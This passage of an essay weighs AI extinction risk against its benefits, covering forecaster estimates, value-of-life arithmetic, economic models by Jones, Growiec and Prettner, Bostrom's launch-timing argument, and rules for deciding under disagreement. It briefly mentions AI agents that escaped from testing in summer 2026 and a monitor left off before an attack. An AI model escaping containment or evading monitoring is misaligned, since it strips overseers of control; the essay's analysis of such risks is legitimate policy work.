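However, the rule is too strict because it compares one person's low figure with another person's high one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some people are more pessimistic or more comfortable with large numbers, and comparing estimates within each column removes much of that difference. AI then ranks first in every column, by a factor of at least three. Second place is disputed, since superforecasters put nuclear war about seven times higher than engineered pandemics, while Ord puts it more than 30 times lower.

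AI's first place also depends on comparing typical forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* looked at the full spread of answers in the tournament and found that the lowest nonzero forecasts were higher for nuclear war than for AI. The forecasters who gave these answers thought extinction from either cause extremely unlikely, and someone who shares their view of AI has good reason to rank nuclear war first.

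## Weighing the risk against expected benefits and other uses of money

A government that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% still has to decide how much to spend on lowering it, and whether the benefits of advanced AI justify taking the risk. The simplest calculations count only people alive now.

### What a small reduction is worth

Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives on average, by Gowers's arithmetic. To compare safety with other uses of money, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay to reduce small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in pay for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower chance of death, together they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. The Stanford economist Charles Jones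 points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that, at that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

The $10 million value of a life comes from choices about tiny risks and is a poor guide to large ones. Few people could pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death, however much they wanted to live. The figure is also American. At that value, eight million lives are worth $80 trillion, but average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, and scaling the value of a life to income lowers the total to about $13 trillion. Many people object to valuing poor people's lives at less. On either total, a program costing tens of billions of dollars would be worth it if it really lowered extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points.

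A program can be worth its cost and still not be the best use of the money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000, for example by handing out malaria nets. Counting only people alive today, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would have to cost less than $40 billion to match that. This is a much stricter limit than $13 trillion, and nobody knows which AI safety projects meet it, because nobody can measure how much any of them lowers the risk.

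### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for that gain. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and all the growth and risk from those years arrive at once. If humanity survives, it keeps its new standard of living forever. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up".

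He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% that people gain, so they should start using the AI. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than their consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten times their consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the whole gain.

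How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. Economists usually assume stronger risk aversion. With a coefficient of 2 on the standard scale, where logarithmic utility is 1, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, each year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and under either assumption people should never start.

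At a coefficient of 2, well-being also has a ceiling. If life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, life with infinite consumption is worth only 7. Going from one to the other would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk and allows for the fact that people would get richer without AI too, by 2% a year. That halves the gain, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%. The table gives his limits for three kinds of success:

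| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100, and he discounts the future by another 1% a year. At those rates a life is worth 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, that rises to about 67, and a 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain. Longer lives alone therefore justify an extinction risk of up to about 25%. Without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

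This is the best argument in the model for accepting a large risk, but it assumes people can get the longer lives only by taking the gamble now. If weaker AI tools or ordinary research could deliver much of the same medicine, the gamble would add less. Jones accepts that it may be better to wait if safety work can lower the risk first. In *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (2024), Tom Houlden extends the model to include economic growth from other sources, as well as pauses for safety work. He finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

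In the model, the level of risk a person should accept also depends on their wealth. Someone very poor gains more from each extra dollar and could reasonably accept a risk that a rich person would refuse. However, the same decision affects everyone, and the people making it at AI companies are mostly rich.

### Why a similar model gives one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without advanced AI with one in which AI takes over and either makes everyone rich or kills everyone. Assuming a risk aversion of 2, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year in the good outcome, they conclude that society should accept the gamble only if the risk of extinction is below 1 in 100,000. That limit is thousands of times stricter than Jones's 7.1%, which assumes the same risk aversion but infinite wealth.

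The gap comes from the different values assigned to staying alive. Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption, based on what Americans pay to avoid danger. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or around $2 billion for an average American. People don't value their lives that highly in practice, since they accept the risk of driving to save an hour. Replacing the 47,000 with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, raises the limit from 1 in 100,000 to about 8%.

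Under logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's limit is 45%, so their model can support nearly any policy, depending on one parameter. They argue that even then society clearly underinvests in safety, because it would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year doubles about every 2.6 years, so living on an eighth of one's income means reaching each standard of living about eight years late. The first years would still be terrible, since most people can't live on an eighth of what they consume now.

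### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output, largely by staying home, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it threatened. His point is that people have already paid a great deal to avoid a risk smaller than many experts' estimates for AI, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

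His main case assumes that the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1% and that people care only about their own lives. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a total of one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%.

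Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In about 65% of the simulations, the best share was at least 1%, which is about $290 billion a year for the United States. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but 1% of American GDP is almost 6,000 times the 2020 figure.

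In a third of the simulations, the right amount to spend was zero. With Jones's other main assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the ten-year risk falls below about 0.3%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 3% by 2100, or about 0.4% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade. In this model, some spending is therefore worthwhile at the experts' estimate but not at the superforecasters'.

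The case for spending something is stronger than the case for spending nothing. Jones's formula assumes that the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the tenth. In practice, people usually do the cheapest and most useful work first, such as checking that an automated monitor is switched on. OpenAI failed to do this before the Hugging Face attack. A few billion dollars could therefore be well spent even if 1% of GDP would be far too much.

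### Bostrom's argument for hurrying

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch a superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will follow. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases the average length of life if

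(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

That calculation allows only two choices, now or never. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations. Some of them are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
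|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The eight months in the middle of the table result from the benefit and harm of waiting being nearly equal. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die in that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of the population die who would have survived an immediate launch.

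However, a 2.5% yearly chance of death is far too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same chance of death every year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the people alive. The rate is that low because much of the world's population is young. Even if we raise it to 0.9% to allow for aging, his formula gives a delay of about nine and a half years instead of eight months. He is still right that lives are lost by waiting, but the lower death rate largely removes the case for a very short delay.

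The best launch time also depends on other assumptions. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk and no progress on safety, it changes from immediately to never. An effective treatment for aging that didn't require superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, because more people alive today would live to see a safer launch.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety work to advance fastest at that stage, when researchers can test the real system. An earlier pause might push AI development into secret military programs, or end just before people needed it. But the plan requires companies to keep control of the system while they test it, and the agents that escaped from testing in summer 2026 are evidence that this is difficult.

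The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had argued for in earlier work. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission and draws no firm policy conclusion, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

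The objection about what people want is serious. In Bostrom's simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, and they might consider the gamble even worse because it would probably end humanity. The model leaves out both reactions because it counts only years of life for existing people.

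### Whether growth makes the world safer

Waiting may have another drawback if the world is already dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

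Faster growth can lower the risk of extinction by shortening the time people spend in each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, the total risk is about 18% over 100 years and 9.5% over 50.

The other reason is that richer people buy more safety. As in Jones's model, extra consumption loses value as people get richer, while staying alive becomes more important to them. Suppose that the yearly risk is 0.1%, times the size of the economy, times the square of the share of output that people consume. They spend the rest on safety. This invented path shows what could happen:

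| Size of the economy | Share consumed | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.10% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.19% |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.025% |

People consume more at every stage, but the risk rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for inequality. It depends on people being willing to pay for safety. In the last row they spend 95% of their output on it, and no country spends even a small fraction of that on preventing extinction. Aschenbrenner also warned in the original paper that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

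This argument gives little support to a race to build advanced AI. The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner is about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a race speeds up what AI can do and may set back work on controlling it. They also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. AI may be such a case. If most of the danger comes once, when AI first becomes able to overpower people, then reaching that point sooner gives people less time to prepare without shortening their time in danger.

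Toby Ord has raised a more general objection that advancing progress may also bring forward the end of humanity. Imagine a civilization that spends one decade at each of five levels of well-being, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then dies out. Its total is 15. Now suppose it skips the first level and starts at 2. If an asteroid destroys it on the same date either way, it gains a decade at level 6 and its total rises to 20. But if a technology discovered at the end of level 5 kills everyone, it dies out a decade earlier and its total falls to 14.

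Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth applies to dangers that threaten people every year until someone finds a solution, because finding it sooner helps, but it is weaker for a danger that comes with a particular invention. Ord concludes that changing which technologies come first is safer than speeding up all of them. For AI, this would mean developing methods of control before more capable systems, which makes sense whoever is right about growth in general.

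### How much future generations add

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one part in 100 million, so if the future could contain 10 quadrillion people, that reduction would save an expected 100 million lives.

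The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this works only if humanity is likely to last a very long time. People who make the argument often believe that the risk is high, and a high risk that continues century after century leaves a short future to save. If the risk in every later century is r, humanity can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one, provided it survives this one. The table shows what it is worth to lower this century's risk by one percentage point:

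| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of a one-point reduction now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 0.06 centuries of human life |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 century |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 centuries |

The first row uses Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century and assumes that the risk never falls. With about 11 billion lives in each century, Bostrom's reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point would then save about 660 lives, not 100 million. The value of reducing the risk is astronomical only if the risk is high now and will soon become very low and stay there.

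A Kuznets curve would be a reason to believe this, but Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's original model the danger grows with consumption. That fits pollution better than AI or engineered diseases, where the danger comes from what people know how to build. Another possible reason is that a well-controlled superintelligence would protect humanity from later threats, which is possible but as speculative as the fear of AI.

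Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical figures without making extinction a minor concern. Even in the first row, the most pessimistic, the value is 0.06 centuries, or six years of life for all of humanity. For a population of eight billion, that is 48 billion years of life. If we count only people alive today and assume each has 40 years left, the same reduction in risk saves 3.2 billion years, so including future people multiplies the value by 15. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring people into existence can reject this increase and use the smaller figure.

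Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments don't need to decide how much future generations matter, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For example, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million per life, this is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States, even if its government counts only Americans alive today. They also argue that an argument based on future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which voters in a democracy would not accept.

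This is a better basis for public policy because it relies on the values that governments already use for road safety and clean air. But it doesn't settle the dispute over probabilities, since no program can lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points if the whole risk is 0.01%.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

An invented example shows how the choice of rule can matter when people disagree this much. A government thinks the risk of extinction is either 0.1% or 10%. It can carry on as before, adopt safeguards that cut the risk by a quarter, or impose a long moratorium that cuts it by 90%. The safeguards delay some useful products, at a cost equivalent to one million deaths. The moratorium delays new medicines for decades, at a cost equivalent to 100 million. The table gives the expected deaths in millions, including these costs:

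| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 800 |
| Safeguards | 7 | 601 |
| Moratorium | 101 | 180 |

A government that follows expected value weights the deaths in each column by the probability it assigns to that column, then chooses the policy with the lowest total. If it gives the 10% estimate a one-in-twenty chance of being right, the safeguards are best, with about 37 million expected deaths compared with 105 million under the moratorium. The moratorium becomes better once that chance is above about 18%, so officials need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below that point.

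Expected value works badly when the probability is a guess, or when one outcome is so large that it overwhelms everything else. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Someone who fully accepted that estimate would let a million people die to get the reduction, even though it would almost certainly make no difference and nobody could check that it was real.

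Under a strict precautionary rule, the government would choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which is the moratorium, at 180 million. The rule needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody agrees on them, but the government would choose the moratorium even if the 10% estimate had a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The rule gives no clear answer when every option could end in disaster. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave people without a defense against an engineered pandemic, and enforcing it might start a war.

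A milder version of precaution gives extra weight to irreversible harm. A decision to delay AI by a year can usually be reversed, unlike the release of a system that kills everyone. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if the harm it does is irreversible. But delay also does irreversible harm, because people die while waiting for a cure, and Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could become permanent.

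The government could instead look for measures that help under many estimates. In both columns of the example, the safeguards are better than carrying on. Real candidates include testing AI agents in properly isolated systems, requiring companies to report escapes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also make it harder for people to build a virus without AI. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% could both support these measures.

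However, such measures may be far too weak. If the risk is 10%, the safeguards leave more than three times as many expected deaths as the moratorium, and people could use the agreement they make possible as an excuse to do nothing more. Some measures that look helpful under every estimate could also increase the risk. Better methods for making AI obey instructions reduce accidents, but they also make AI more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon and may encourage companies to release more powerful systems sooner.
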